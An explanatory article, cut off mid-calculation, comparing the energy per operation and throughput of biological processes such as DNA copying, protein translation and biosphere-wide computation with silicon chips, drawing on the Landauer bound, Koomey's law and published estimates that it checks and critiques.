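# Biological and silicon computing efficiency: how they are compared and when parity is projected

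## The comparison and its units

Researchers compare the efficiency of biological and silicon computing by how much energy each uses to process information. Cells copy their DNA and build proteins from its instructions, and brains pass signals between nerve cells. Each of these processes turns an input into an output, so a researcher can treat it as computation, count its steps and calculate the energy used per step. The ratio between this figure and the same figure for a computer chip is the gap. Because chips have improved at a fairly regular pace for decades, some writers use the gap to project a date for parity, when silicon would equal biology on the chosen measure.

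People make the comparison for different reasons. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) examines how close natural selection has brought life to the most efficient computation that physics allows. Scientific American's *Why Do Computers Use So Much Energy?* addresses the more practical question of whether cells and brains use tricks that computer engineers could borrow. Others want to forecast artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil built well-known predictions around the date when available hardware would in some sense equal a human brain, as Carlsmith (2020) recounts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

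### Operations, energy and throughput

An operation is the unit of computation that an analyst decides to count. Carlsmith describes it as a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer can carry out and that the analysis treats as basic. The smallest candidate in a chip is a bit flip, the change of one binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. Scientific computing and AI usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each stored as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assignments, which give variables their values. A single FLOP consists of many simpler logic operations, so a machine's count in FLOPs will differ widely from its count in bit flips.

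A cell's computation can be counted in other units. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical building block, called nucleotides, which work like letters in a text. Proteins are chains of twenty kinds of amino acid. Copying one nucleotide or adding one amino acid to a growing protein is a natural choice of operation, because the cell repeats the step many times and each repetition has a definite correct result. For the brain, analysts often start from a signal crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, and then estimate how many FLOPs a computer would need to reproduce its effect.

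What counts as computation in biology is partly a matter of convention. Kempes and colleagues accept a biological process as computation if it is reliable and repeatable, especially if one can clearly model it as a digital operation. Many processes meet this standard, and some occur inside others. A nerve cell that takes part in a thought is also building proteins, and networks of chemical reactions inside it regulate both activities. Nobody has counted all these computations. Kempes and colleagues deliberately counted only a few of the simplest, so their total is a lower bound on what the organism computes.

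Energy per operation is the main measure of efficiency in this field, in joules. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.) Throughput is the number of operations that a whole system performs each second: FLOP/s for floating-point operations, NOPS for nucleotide operations per second, AAOPS for amino acid operations per second. One equation connects the two measures:

energy per operation = power ÷ throughput

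A hypothetical machine that draws 100 watts and performs 10^12 operations a second uses 10^-10 joules per operation. Studies of computers often give the inverse, operations per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the same machine performs 3.6 × 10^16 operations per kilowatt-hour. Biologists have their own unit, the ATP equivalent, which is the energy a cell releases by splitting one molecule of ATP, its main fuel. Kempes and colleagues use a value of 47.7 kilojoules per mole, or 7.9 × 10^-20 joules per molecule.

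Throughput describes only part of a computer's capability. Carlsmith points out that a machine must also store the information it needs and move it to the right place in time, or its arithmetic units sit idle. His estimates in FLOP/s assume adequate memory and communication, and they do not cover whether anyone has written the software.

### The Landauer bound

Comparing joules per operation shows which of two systems is more efficient. Both can also be compared with a fixed physical benchmark, which comes from IBM physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 argument about erasing information.

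In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well means 0 and the right well means 1. To reset the bit to 1, an operator who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the barrier and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side, using no net energy. If the particle is already on the right, the operator does nothing. But a computer usually applies the same push whatever the bit's value, and without friction no single push can bring the particle to rest in the same well from both starting positions. Frictionless motion also works in reverse, so the same end state, run backwards, would have to lead to two different starting positions, which is impossible. The reset therefore has to give off some energy as heat.

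The minimum heat released by resetting a bit follows from entropy, which here measures how many states a system might be in. Before the reset the bit could be in either well, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature T means heat of at least kT ln 2. This minimum is called the Landauer bound, and at a room temperature of 300 kelvin it is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

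Few useful computations consist of erasing one bit, and the modern form of the result is more general. Kempes and colleagues write the least work for a computation as

minimum work = kT [S(initial) − S(final)]

Here S is Shannon entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all the states the system could be in, where p is the probability of each. It is zero when the state is certain and largest when every state is equally likely. For the single bit, the initial probabilities are ½ and ½, so S(initial) = ln 2 = 0.693. After the reset, one state has probability 1, so S(final) = 0 and the formula gives kT ln 2 again. If the bit was already 1 nine times out of ten, S(initial) is only 0.325 and the minimum falls to 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, although Landauer had noted that a machine benefits from this lower minimum only if its designer fits the reset to the known bias. An operation that reduces four equally likely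 states to one has a minimum of kT ln 4, twice the one-bit figure.

Landauer's example of a larger computation has three bits, p, q and r. In one cycle the machine replaces both p and q with the old value of r, and replaces r with 1 if p and q were both 1 and with 0 otherwise. The eight equally likely starting states lead to four final states, two with probability ⅜ and two with ⅛. The entropy drops from 2.08k to 1.26k, so the minimum heat is 0.82 kT, or 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. Landauer's paper gives 1.18 kT, which is close to the drop in bits, but the formula uses natural logarithms.

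The general formula assumes that all the states have the same energy at the beginning and at the end; otherwise, the minimum also includes the change in average energy. A process reaches the minimum only if it is thermodynamically reversible, an ideal that real devices can approach by working very slowly. The earlier proofs covered only processes like erasure, whose result does not depend on the input. *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015) removed that restriction by adding a memory that records the input, controls the rest of the process and is then wiped. It also shows that a computer built for one mix of inputs generally wastes additional work on a different mix.

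Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains that the bound applies to logically irreversible steps, those in which two different earlier states lead to the same later one. It is sometimes overstated as a minimum for all computing. Copying data into a blank register can be undone, and in principle has no minimum energy use. Landauer thought that a machine limited to reversible steps would be useless in practice, because it would fill up with intermediate results and somebody would have to clear the space for them beforehand. Bennett replies that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as a chain of reversible steps, without needing much more time or memory, if the machine keeps a copy of its input.

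*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports that present-day computers dissipate many orders of magnitude more energy per logic operation than the Landauer bound. Comparisons with biology use the bound as a yardstick. Choosing among twenty amino acids is a bigger operation than choosing between 0 and 1, so the energy used for each is expressed as a multiple of its own minimum. This multiple does not measure how useful the operation is. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) places living and engineered systems on one scale of this sort, but warns that a system's position on the scale does not translate directly into how efficiently it responds to a stimulus.

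### Three kinds of parity

Claims that silicon will catch up with biology can mean at least three things, and writers often run them together.

- Parity in energy per operation: a chip spends no more joules on an operation than a cell or a brain spends on the operation it is being matched with. The size of the two systems does not matter.
- Parity in throughput with one brain: a computer performs as many operations per second as one human brain, or as many as it would take to do what the brain does.
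- Parity in throughput with all life: the world's computers together perform as many operations per second as all living things together.

Since throughput is power divided by energy per operation, a less efficient system can match a more efficient one by drawing more power. If silicon needed a million times as much energy per operation as some biological system, a computer drawing a million times as much power would match that system's throughput, but the gap in energy per operation would remain. Conversely, a tiny chip could equal a cell in joules per operation while its throughput remained negligible compared with that of the living world.

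Parity with a brain is also ambiguous because a brain has no FLOP/s rating. Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, without assuming that the brain does anything like floating-point arithmetic. *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* derives an upper limit on the whole biosphere's rate of computation from the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The same limit would apply to a civilisation that stayed on the surface and ran its computers on sunlight alone.

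The three kinds of parity also require different growth rates. Energy per operation falls as chips become more efficient. One machine's throughput can grow through greater efficiency or larger size, and the world's total throughput also depends on the number of machines. If throughput per machine and the number of machines each double every two years, total throughput doubles every year.

### From a gap to a date

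If a silicon figure doubles every D years, it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D) after t years. Parity arrives when that factor equals the gap, which gives

years to parity = doubling time × log2(gap)

The number of doublings needed to close the gap is the base-2 logarithm of its size. A millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Parity is then 30 years away if each doubling takes 18 months, or 40 years away if each takes two years.

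Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, errors in the gap have a fairly small effect on the answer. A gap ten times larger adds only 3.3 doublings, or five years at the 18-month pace. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, as the ten-year difference in the example shows. The formula also assumes that the doubling continues at the same pace until parity, but whether it will depends on engineering and physics.

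A projection of parity depends on four inputs, each with its own uncertainty. The first is the number of operations that a cell, a brain or the biosphere performs, which depends on what the analyst counts as an operation. The second is the biological energy use, which depends on the accounting boundary, meaning which uses of energy are counted as part of the computation. An analyst who studies protein building can count only the energy for joining an amino acid to the chain, or can add the energy for preparing the amino acid or for replacing proteins that wear out. Kempes and colleagues hold that no such choice is right or wrong, because different boundaries suit different scientific questions. That is reasonable for a study of cells, but a comparison with silicon needs similar boundaries on both sides, because a narrow boundary on one side and a wide one on the other will produce a gap that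 comes from the accounting.

The silicon figure has the same difficulty, since it may cover the processor alone or also include disk drives, cooling and power supply losses. It also depends on the machine's load. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, measured computers at full load and noted that servers in typical business use came near full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time.

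The last input is the growth rate, which usually comes from one of two empirical trends. Moore's law, in Gordon Moore's 1975 version, is that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Koomey's law is that the number of computations per joule also doubles regularly, and between 1946 and 2009 it did so every 1.57 years. The two trends kept roughly in step because smaller transistors also used less power.

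The 18-month figure is strictly neither Moore's nor Koomey's. It comes from a popular saying that computing performance doubles every 18 months. Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never said this, although it fits the record of personal computers well. Koomey's own rate did not last either. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he found a slower pace after 2000. AI Impacts, in *Electrical efficiency of computing*, accepted the trend but did not know how the research measured "computations". This matters because a rate for one kind of operation may not hold for another.

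## The energy cost of copying and translating genetic information in a cell

Protein building is the cellular computation whose energy use has been studied most closely. Kempes and colleagues calculated that it uses about 26 times the minimum energy set by the generalized Landauer bound, and that copying DNA uses about 165 times its own minimum. Both multiples depend on which energy uses the calculation includes, and other physicists who study molecular copying include different ones.

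### How a ribosome writes a protein

To build a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), a similar chain that carries the instructions to a ribosome. The ribosome is a molecular machine that joins amino acids together, a process called translation. Each group of three nucleotides in the mRNA, called a codon, stands for one amino acid. A small molecule called transfer RNA (tRNA) links the two by holding an amino acid at one end and sticking to the matching codon at the other.

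An enzyme first loads each tRNA with its amino acid. Loaded tRNAs diffuse through the cell until one that matches the current codon binds in the ribosome. The ribosome then joins the new amino acid to the growing chain and moves three nucleotides along the mRNA. At the top speed that Kempes and colleagues use, 63 nucleotides a second, a ribosome adds 21 amino acids a second and finishes a protein of average length, 325 amino acids, in about 15 seconds.

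Translation produces the same protein from a given mRNA each time, with few mistakes, so it meets their test for computation. In their model, the ribosome writes a string in a twenty-letter alphabet, one letter per operation.

Each addition takes four ATP equivalents, two to load the tRNA and two for the ribosome's part of the work. The energy per operation is therefore

4 × 7.92 × 10^-20 J = 3.17 × 10^-19 J per amino acid

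The minimum comes from counting the strings that the cell could have written. Suppose that the cell contains a very large pool of amino acids, with all twenty types equally common. A random string of 325 could then be any of 20^325 equally likely sequences, and only one of them is the required protein. The entropy falls from ln(20^325), which equals 325 ln 20, to zero. At 300 kelvin the generalized Landauer bound gives

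minimum work = kT × 325 ln 20 = 4.03 × 10^-18 J per protein

The minimum energy needed per amino acid is kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules, whether a protein has 325 amino acids or some other number. Cells actually use 26 times this minimum.

DNA has four letters, so the minimum energy for copying one nucleotide is kT ln 4, or 5.74 × 10^-21 joules. Kempes and colleagues estimate that copying actually takes 12 ATP equivalents per nucleotide, or 9.50 × 10^-19 joules, which is 165 times the minimum.

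The figures for DNA copying and protein building probably cover different steps, so they don't show that cells copy DNA six times less efficiently than they build proteins. The four ATP equivalents for an amino acid exclude the energy used to make it. The 12 for a nucleotide probably include more than joining it to the chain, because the same paper's figure for joining a nucleotide to mRNA is only one or two ATP. If joining a DNA nucleotide also takes two, the multiple falls from 165 to about 28, almost the same as for translation.

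### Moving the accounting boundary

Kempes and colleagues recalculate the translation figure under several other assumptions. Some change the energy attributed to the cell, and others change the minimum. The multiples below follow from their numbers.

| What the calculation includes | Actual cost (J per amino acid) | Minimum (J per amino acid) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ATP, large pool with equal shares | 3.17 × 10^-19 | 1.24 × 10^-20 | 26 |
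| Only the two ATP used at the ribosome | 1.58 × 10^-19 | 1.24 × 10^-20 | 13 |
| Four ATP plus the mRNA | 5.5 to 7.9 × 10^-19 | 1.24 × 10^-20 | 45 to 64 |
| Four ATP, pool with exactly the parts for one protein | 3.17 × 10^-19 | 1.19 × 10^-20 | 27 |
| Four ATP, every single amino acid distinguishable | 3.17 × 10^-19 | 1.99 × 10^-20 | 16 |

The two-ATP version leaves out the loading of tRNA, treating it as preparation. The mRNA version includes that step and adds the making of mRNA, to cover the whole path from DNA to protein. Each amino acid needs three nucleotides of mRNA, at one or two ATP per nucleotide, which adds three to six ATP to the original four. This is an upper figure because it assigns all the energy used to make the mRNA to one protein. Ribosomes usually read an mRNA many times before the cell breaks it down, and ten readings would cut the addition to between 0.3 and 0.6 ATP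 per amino acid.

The pool of amino acids matters less, unless it is very unusual. The most extreme case in the paper, unlike any ordinary protein, has 324 copies of one amino acid and a single copy of another, and is built from a pool of exactly those 325 molecules. Only 325 arrangements are possible, so the minimum energy for the whole protein drops to 2.40 × 10^-20 joules and the multiple rises to about 4,300. For a realistic pool with unequal shares, the paper's appendix gives the minimum for adding an amino acid as kT times the negative logarithm of its share of the pool. An amino acid that makes up 1 percent of the pool has a minimum of 4.6 kT, compared with 3.0 kT for one that makes up 5 percent.

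The calculation also ignores the energy of the chemical bonds and treats the pool as a one-dimensional line of amino acids. In a real cell, the amino acids are scattered through three dimensions, so gathering them into a chain reduces their entropy further. A fuller calculation would therefore give a higher minimum energy and make the ribosome look more efficient.

Under plausible assumptions, translation uses between about 13 and 64 times its minimum energy. This fivefold range is small compared with the gap of about six orders of magnitude that the same paper reports between translation and supercomputers, but it can easily reverse which of two biological processes ranks as more efficient.

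### Repair and cell size

A ribosome's energy per operation doesn't account for the proteins a living cell has to replace. A cell preparing to divide has to build a second set of proteins and also replace those that break down in the meantime. Kempes and colleagues call building the second set useful translation, and they divide the energy for all translation by the number of amino acids in that set.

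They assume that ribosomes and other proteins decay at the same rate, 6.2 × 10^-5 per second, which is a half-life of about three hours. For bacteria, their equations then reduce to

useful cost = ribosome's cost × (1 + decay rate ÷ growth rate)

A bacterium that doubles every hour uses 1.3 times as much energy as the ribosome alone for each unit of protein that goes into growth rather than repair. A bacterium that doubles every 28 hours uses ten times as much as the ribosome, because nine-tenths of its protein building is repair. Smaller bacterial species generally grow more slowly, and the smallest are over ten times less efficient than the largest, which come close to the 3.17 × 10^-19 joules of a single ribosome.

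The paper reports that yeast and mammalian cells also come close to the ribosome's cost. The mammalian result is doubtful because its inputs include 170,000 protein molecules in a cell with 12.7 million ribosomes, whereas mammalian cells contain billions of protein molecules. The calculation also assumes that the cell divides every 47.5 hours. At that rate, and with a protein half-life of three hours, the formula above would give a useful cost about 16 times the ribosome's. Many mammalian proteins last much longer than three hours, so the true multiple is probably lower, but the published inputs do not show that it is close to one.

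DNA shows the opposite trend with size. Copying one nucleotide takes the same energy regardless of genome size, but larger genomes have fewer genes per nucleotide. The formula that Kempes and colleagues use for the number of genes implies about 1,100 nucleotides per gene in a genome of a million nucleotides, and about 7,700 in a genome of a hundred million. The energy used to copy the genome, divided by the number of genes, therefore rises about sevenfold. Whether this counts as waste depends on what the rest of the DNA does, which the paper does not measure.

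The low multiple for translation is consistent with natural selection having made the process efficient, but the paper claims no more than that. Most chemical processes that could do the same job might be about as efficient, and nobody has worked out how efficient the alternatives would be.

### The rival account of copying

The main alternative starts from the fact that a useful copy must separate from its template. *Fundamental costs in the production and destruction of persistent polymer copies* (2016), by Ouldridge and ten Wolde, examines how this separation affects the energy budget. While a new chain grows along its template, the attraction between matching units helps put the right ones in place. Pulling the two chains apart takes as much energy as the attraction supplied. Once separated, a correct copy is no more stable than an incorrect one.

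Specifying the sequence therefore takes extra work, and a more accurate copy takes more. If all the units are equally stable, the extra work for a perfect copy is kT ln m per unit, where m is the number of types. For proteins this is kT ln 20, the same as the minimum Kempes and colleagues calculated. The two accounts differ over what happens to the energy. Ouldridge and ten Wolde point out that an ideal copying process stores this work as free energy in the finished chain instead of turning it into heat. A suitable process could in principle recover that energy by running the copying backwards.

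Cells lose the energy stored in RNA and protein sequences when they break down old molecules, because the enzymes they use act regardless of sequence. Charles Bennett had argued that this kind of breakdown must dissipate at least kT ln m per unit. Ouldridge and ten Wolde found that the loss is smaller when the chains already vary widely in sequence, since their entropy is then higher. This correction is small for accurate copies of a limited number of templates, as in a cell.

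The calculation also allows the template to vary. A copy then carries information about which template it came from, called mutual information. This information is a store of free energy as long as one can match each copy to its template. When copies of many different templates mix, as they do in a cell, this matching is no longer possible and the stored free energy becomes unusable. If the mixing is irreversible, the free energy lost is kT times the mutual information.

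Kempes and colleagues include no such term because they fix one mRNA from the start. They reply that Ouldridge and ten Wolde in effect end the computation before the cell breaks down the mRNA to reuse its nucleotides, a step that removes the mutual information. They add that the other calculation omits the change in the pool of amino acids, which their own calculation measures, so the two calculations measure different things.

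This reply is fair, but the dispute matters little for a comparison with silicon. The two sides disagree about whether kT ln 20 is energy stored or energy used for computing, and that amount is only about 4 percent of what a cell uses to add an amino acid. The remaining 96 percent or so is above the minimum on either view.

Part of that excess is unavoidable in any process that runs by itself. The minimum applies to copying that proceeds infinitely slowly, with outside help at each stage. In a cell, the template can only speed up the correct reactions relative to the incorrect ones, and this produces accurate copies only if the chemistry is driven away from equilibrium. *Non-equilibrium correlations in minimal dynamical models of polymer copying* (2018) tested several models of such a process. With the weakest possible driving, both accuracy and efficiency fell to zero. Both improved with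 stronger driving, and efficiency peaked when the driving was moderate. Efficiency here compares the free energy stored in the ordered sequence with the chemical work used to make it. *The Interplay of Heterogeneity and Product Detachment in Templated Polymer Copying* (2024) uses the same definition.

### Minimum energy in recent copying models

*Nonequilibrium Transitions in a Template Copying Ensemble* (Genthon, Modes and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis from single copies to populations of molecules. It models a template surrounded by loose units and fuel. New chains can form on the template, using fuel, or spontaneously, with a random sequence. With m types of unit, a chain of length L has m^L possible sequences, only one of which is correct. Accurate copies therefore outnumber random ones in long chains only if the fuel supplies at least kT ln m per unit, whatever the accuracy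 of the template. Genthon and colleagues call this threshold the Landauer limit. It is 1.4 kT for DNA and 3.0 kT for protein, the same minima as before, although the assumptions are quite different.

Genthon and colleagues speculate that their model may also explain why cells use a small alphabet for DNA and a large one for protein. With more types of unit, the same information fits in a shorter chain and takes less energy to copy, but errors become more common. The model treats the many stages of copying as a single step, and the researchers suggest experiments that could test it.

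A cell needs this much energy to be available, but in principle it does not have to dissipate it, as Qureshi, Ouldridge and Poulton (2024) show in *Information propagation in far-from-equilibrium molecular templating networks is optimised by pseudo-equilibrium systems*. They consider a steady state in which a system constantly makes and destroys molecules by several routes. The accuracy of the mixture depends on the difference in free energy between the routes. In the best arrangement, however, each product forms and breaks down along the same route, close to its own equilibrium, so the system dissipates almost no energy, like a battery that has a voltage but delivers hardly any current. Bennett's kT ln 4 per nucleotide therefore applies to making RNA by one route and destroying it by another, as cells do, but not to every conceivable system.

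Accuracy considerably raises the required difference between the routes. Qureshi and colleagues use the example of tRNA loading, which has about 400 possible pairings of codon and amino acid. An error rate of one in 100,000 requires a difference of about 17 kT, or roughly one ATP, whereas the simple estimate for a perfect choice among 400 options, kT ln 400, is only 6 kT. Cells use two ATP for this step. Not all of the required 17 kT has to become heat, but it suggests that much of the apparent excess goes towards accuracy.

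Assembling the DNA chain also requires energy. *Information-to-energy trade-offs and the optimal alphabet of polymer replication* (Hernández, 2026) uses the model of Genthon and colleagues to calculate how much information a copying system transmits per unit of fuel energy. This efficiency depends on the energy needed to add each unit to the chain. A four-letter alphabet would be the most efficient if adding a unit took about 1.4 kT, but for DNA it takes between 14 and 22 kT, mostly because of the chemical bond and the low concentration of free nucleotides. Even under ideal conditions, the fuel therefore has to supply 10 to 16 times the minimum energy needed to copy the information. Hernández suggests that the high assembly energy is useful because it stops random chains from forming without a template.

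Twelve ATP equivalents are about 230 kT, which is still 10 to 16 times the fuel energy that DNA copying needs in this model. The rest of the factor of 165 for DNA comes from chemistry that the Landauer calculation leaves out by design. This split is approximate because the model is simple.

All the minima so far assume perfect copies, and real ones contain mistakes. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives the corrected minimum per unit as

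minimum work = kT × (ln m − entropy of the errors)

An error rate of one wrong amino acid in a thousand lowers the theoretical minimum energy for making a protein by less than half a percent. The effect grows quickly with the error rate, and in Hernández's calculation, an error rate of 2 percent destroys almost 10 percent of the information. Cells keep errors rare by proofreading, which means checking a unit after it attaches and removing it if it is wrong. Proofreading uses additional fuel, so accuracy raises actual energy use much more than it raises the theoretical minimum.

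### Whether writing a fixed string is computation

Whether copying and translating genetic information counts as computation depends on the definition. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) defines computation in a living system broadly, as using inputs, such as temperature or chemical gradients, to produce outputs, such as growth or movement. This includes almost everything that a cell does. A narrower definition could exclude translation, because a ribosome builds a protein that its mRNA already specifies, while a processor calculates results that nobody knew beforehand.

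*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) takes a stricter approach (Wolpert also co-wrote the cell study). It defines the computation a physical system performs by using a set of maps to match the system's changes over time to the steps of an abstract machine. Translation seems to meet this definition. The matching machine reads three letters, looks them up in a table of 64 codons, and either writes the corresponding amino acid or stops. Different inputs produce different outputs, so the process computes a function.

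A ribosome is a very limited computer. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2020) describes a computation problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a general-purpose system as one that can solve many such problems. A universal system can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A ribosome translates each new mRNA using the same table, which matches codons to amino acids, and no mRNA can make it add two numbers. It also doesn't build on earlier results, as a processor does when it multiplies two numbers and uses the product in the next step.

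The minimum of kT ln 20 per amino acid is the energy needed to copy a hypothetical amino acid sequence into a real protein. It does not include the energy used to convert codons into amino acids. In their appendix, Kempes and colleagues divide the path from DNA to protein into imaginary reversible steps. One step converts the codons into the hypothetical sequence, and a later step undoes the conversion and recovers all its energy. The calculation has the same form as Landauer's for erasing a bit, with twenty options for each amino acid instead of two for each bit.

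The closest equivalent in a computer is therefore writing known data to memory. Each amino acid, one of twenty, encodes log2(20), or 4.3 bits, and each nucleotide encodes 2 bits. On the figures above, a ribosome uses 7.3 × 10^-20 joules per bit written and DNA copying uses 4.8 × 10^-19. An amino acid operation and a FLOP are different kinds of work, so the ratio of their energy use does not show which system computes more efficiently.

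## The computing throughput of the whole biosphere

Four published estimates put the throughput of the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth, at anywhere from about 3 × 10^29 to 10^41 operations per second. The estimates differ partly because some researchers count the copying of DNA as the operation, while others count the making of RNA, the building of proteins or the emission of light by protein fibres. Most of the disagreement comes from the assumed rate. The largest totals assume that the machinery in every cell runs at top speed all the time, which would take far more energy than life has.

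### The stock of DNA

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, calculated that all organisms together contain 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, each of which is a nucleotide and its partner on the opposite strand of DNA. For each group of organisms, they multiplied the number of cells by an average genome size. Prokaryotes, which are bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus, number about 5 × 10^30 and have about 3.2 million base pairs each, for a total of 1.6 × 10^37. Plants have far fewer cells but much larger genomes, averaging 6 billion base pairs, and contribute 3.6 × 10^37. Everything else, including animals and viruses, adds about 2 percent.

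The plant cell count is based on four estimates of the world's plant biomass. They average 1.2 × 10^18 grams, which at 2 × 10^-10 grams per cell gives 6.1 × 10^27 cells. Elsewhere the same paper gives 2.4 × 10^28, a figure repeated on the *Total number of cells* page of BioNumbers, an online database of biological quantities. That figure is four times too high, apparently because it uses the sum of the four biomass estimates instead of their average. The DNA total uses the average, so the error does not affect it.

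The stated uncertainty is large, at plus or minus 3.6 × 10^37 base pairs, but Landenmark and colleagues obtained a similar total, 5.9 × 10^37, with a rougher method that assumes DNA makes up 3 percent of the organic carbon in the biosphere. They regard their main estimate as a lower bound, partly because they counted only one copy of the genome per cell in every group except animals. Wood biases the estimate upward, since much of it consists of dead cells that have lost their DNA. The estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten.

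To turn this stock into a throughput, they counted transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. The enzyme that does this, RNA polymerase, moves along the DNA at about 30 bases per second. Their calculation was

5.3 × 10^37 base pairs × 30 per second = 1.6 × 10^39 NOPS

The researchers call this the potential computing power of the biosphere because nobody knows how much of the world's DNA is being transcribed at any moment. In a well-fed laboratory culture of the bacterium *E. coli*, about a quarter of the genes are active, and they expect the share in nature to be much lower. In their abstract, they therefore claim only that the biosphere's speed exceeds 10^24 NOPS. This threshold is simply one yottaNOPS, the unit they use for the result, and the claim would hold even if the true rate were a million billion times lower than the potential one.

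The potential figure also has a flaw that the paper does not mention. Thirty bases per second is the speed of one enzyme, so multiplying it by the number of base pairs assumes that every base pair has its own enzyme. Each RNA polymerase covers roughly 35 base pairs, so even if enzymes sat end to end along all the DNA in the world, they could transcribe only about 5 × 10^37 nucleotides per second.

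### DNA copied during growth

Gregory Laughlin, an astronomer, had already made a much lower estimate on his blog in 2014, by starting from the growth of living things. Kempes and colleagues build on it. (They also cite a different Laughlin, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, on the energy use of nerve cells.) The blog post *the singularity* (2025) repeats the calculation, which has four steps:

- Life produces about 10^18 grams of new living matter a year, including its water.
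- At a billionth of a gram per cell, this makes 10^27 new cells.
- Each new cell requires the copying of about a billion base pairs.
- Copying one base pair counts as about ten bit operations.

The product is 10^37 bit operations per year, or 3 × 10^29 per second. The second and third steps describe something like an animal cell, but bacteria would give nearly the same answer. A bacterium weighs about a thousand times less and has a genome about 300 times smaller, so it has only about three times as much DNA per gram.

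Laughlin expressed the result in oklo, a unit he devised that equals one bit operation per gram per second. The name comes from natural nuclear reactors that ran at Oklo, in Gabon, about two billion years ago. Dividing 3 × 10^29 by the Earth's mass of 6 × 10^27 grams gives only 50 oklo, because nearly all of that mass is rock. Dividing it by the 2 × 10^18 grams of living matter that Landenmark and colleagues estimate gives about 10^11 oklo.

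Kempes and colleagues used the unit to compare different kinds of cells. At their maximum growth rates, most bacteria perform the same number of amino acid operations per gram to within a factor of ten. Yeast performs about ten times as many as an average-sized bacterium, while a mammalian cell performs about as many as the bacterium.

Laughlin's 2025 post *the singularity* compares the computing throughput of the world's computers with that of the biosphere. He guessed that the computers were equivalent to 30 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, each performing 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 100 bit operations per FLOP, that is 6 × 10^24 bit operations per second, or 0.001 oklo, which is 50,000 times less than the biosphere's throughput. The ratio depends on two rules of thumb, ten bit operations per base pair and 100 per FLOP, and changing either would change it proportionally. Laughlin admits that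 nobody else has adopted the oklo, apparently overlooking its use by Kempes and colleagues.

For the slowest-growing bacteria, Kempes and colleagues give a total of 2.54 × 10^29 nucleotide operations and 1.86 × 10^30 amino acid operations per second. They do not show the arithmetic. If the first figure refers to the 1.6 × 10^37 base pairs that Landenmark and colleagues found in prokaryotes, each cell copies its genome once every two years.

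That rate accounts for almost all of the difference from 1.6 × 10^39, which is a factor of about 6 billion. Leaving out plants and other organisms with larger cells accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of 2 billion is the difference between processing each base pair once every two years and 30 times a second.

Kempes and colleagues say that their nucleotide total agrees well with Laughlin's, but the units differ. His 3 × 10^29 bit operations correspond to only 3 × 10^28 base pairs, about eight times fewer than theirs. Their nucleotide and amino acid totals are also hard to reconcile. A bacterium contains at least 100 amino acids in its proteins for each base pair in its DNA, and it has to double both before it divides. Its amino acid operations should therefore outnumber its nucleotide operations by a factor of 100 or more. The published totals differ by a factor of seven,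 so either the amino acid total is too low or the nucleotide total is too high.

In the same paper, Kempes and colleagues divide these totals by the sunlight available to life, which gives 4.98 × 10^12 nucleotide operations and 3.65 × 10^13 amino acid operations per joule. Laughlin's figure is 2 × 10^12 bit operations per joule. These figures imply that Kempes and colleagues assumed 5.1 × 10^16 watts of usable sunlight and Laughlin about 1.5 × 10^17 watts, which is close to all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

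A single ribosome adds 3.2 × 10^18 amino acids per joule, about 86,000 times the biosphere's figure. The biosphere's figure is lower because it counts all incoming sunlight as energy input. Most of that sunlight never enters a cell, and cells use most of the energy they capture for purposes other than building proteins. Kempes and colleagues therefore call their per-joule figure for protein building an extreme lower bound on the biosphere's efficiency.

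They also calculated how many amino acid operations per second the world's bacteria would perform if all of them grew as fast as they could. Their chart shows a range from 10^36 to 10^40, depending on the average cell size. They warn that this does not represent most of the Earth's biomass, much of which hardly grows at all.

### Light in protein fibres

The largest total comes from *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025), which counts an optical event instead of a chemical one. The protein fibres that form a cell's internal scaffolding contain the amino acid tryptophan, which absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When n tryptophan molecules share one photon, a single particle of light, they can emit it up to n times as fast as one molecule could alone, an effect called superradiance.

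Kurian takes 10^13 operations per second as the maximum for a fibre. He then assumes 465 billion tonnes of carbon in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), a billionth of a gram of carbon per cell, and 100 fibres per cell:

4.65 × 10^26 cells × 100 fibres × 10^13 per second = 4.65 × 10^41 operations per second

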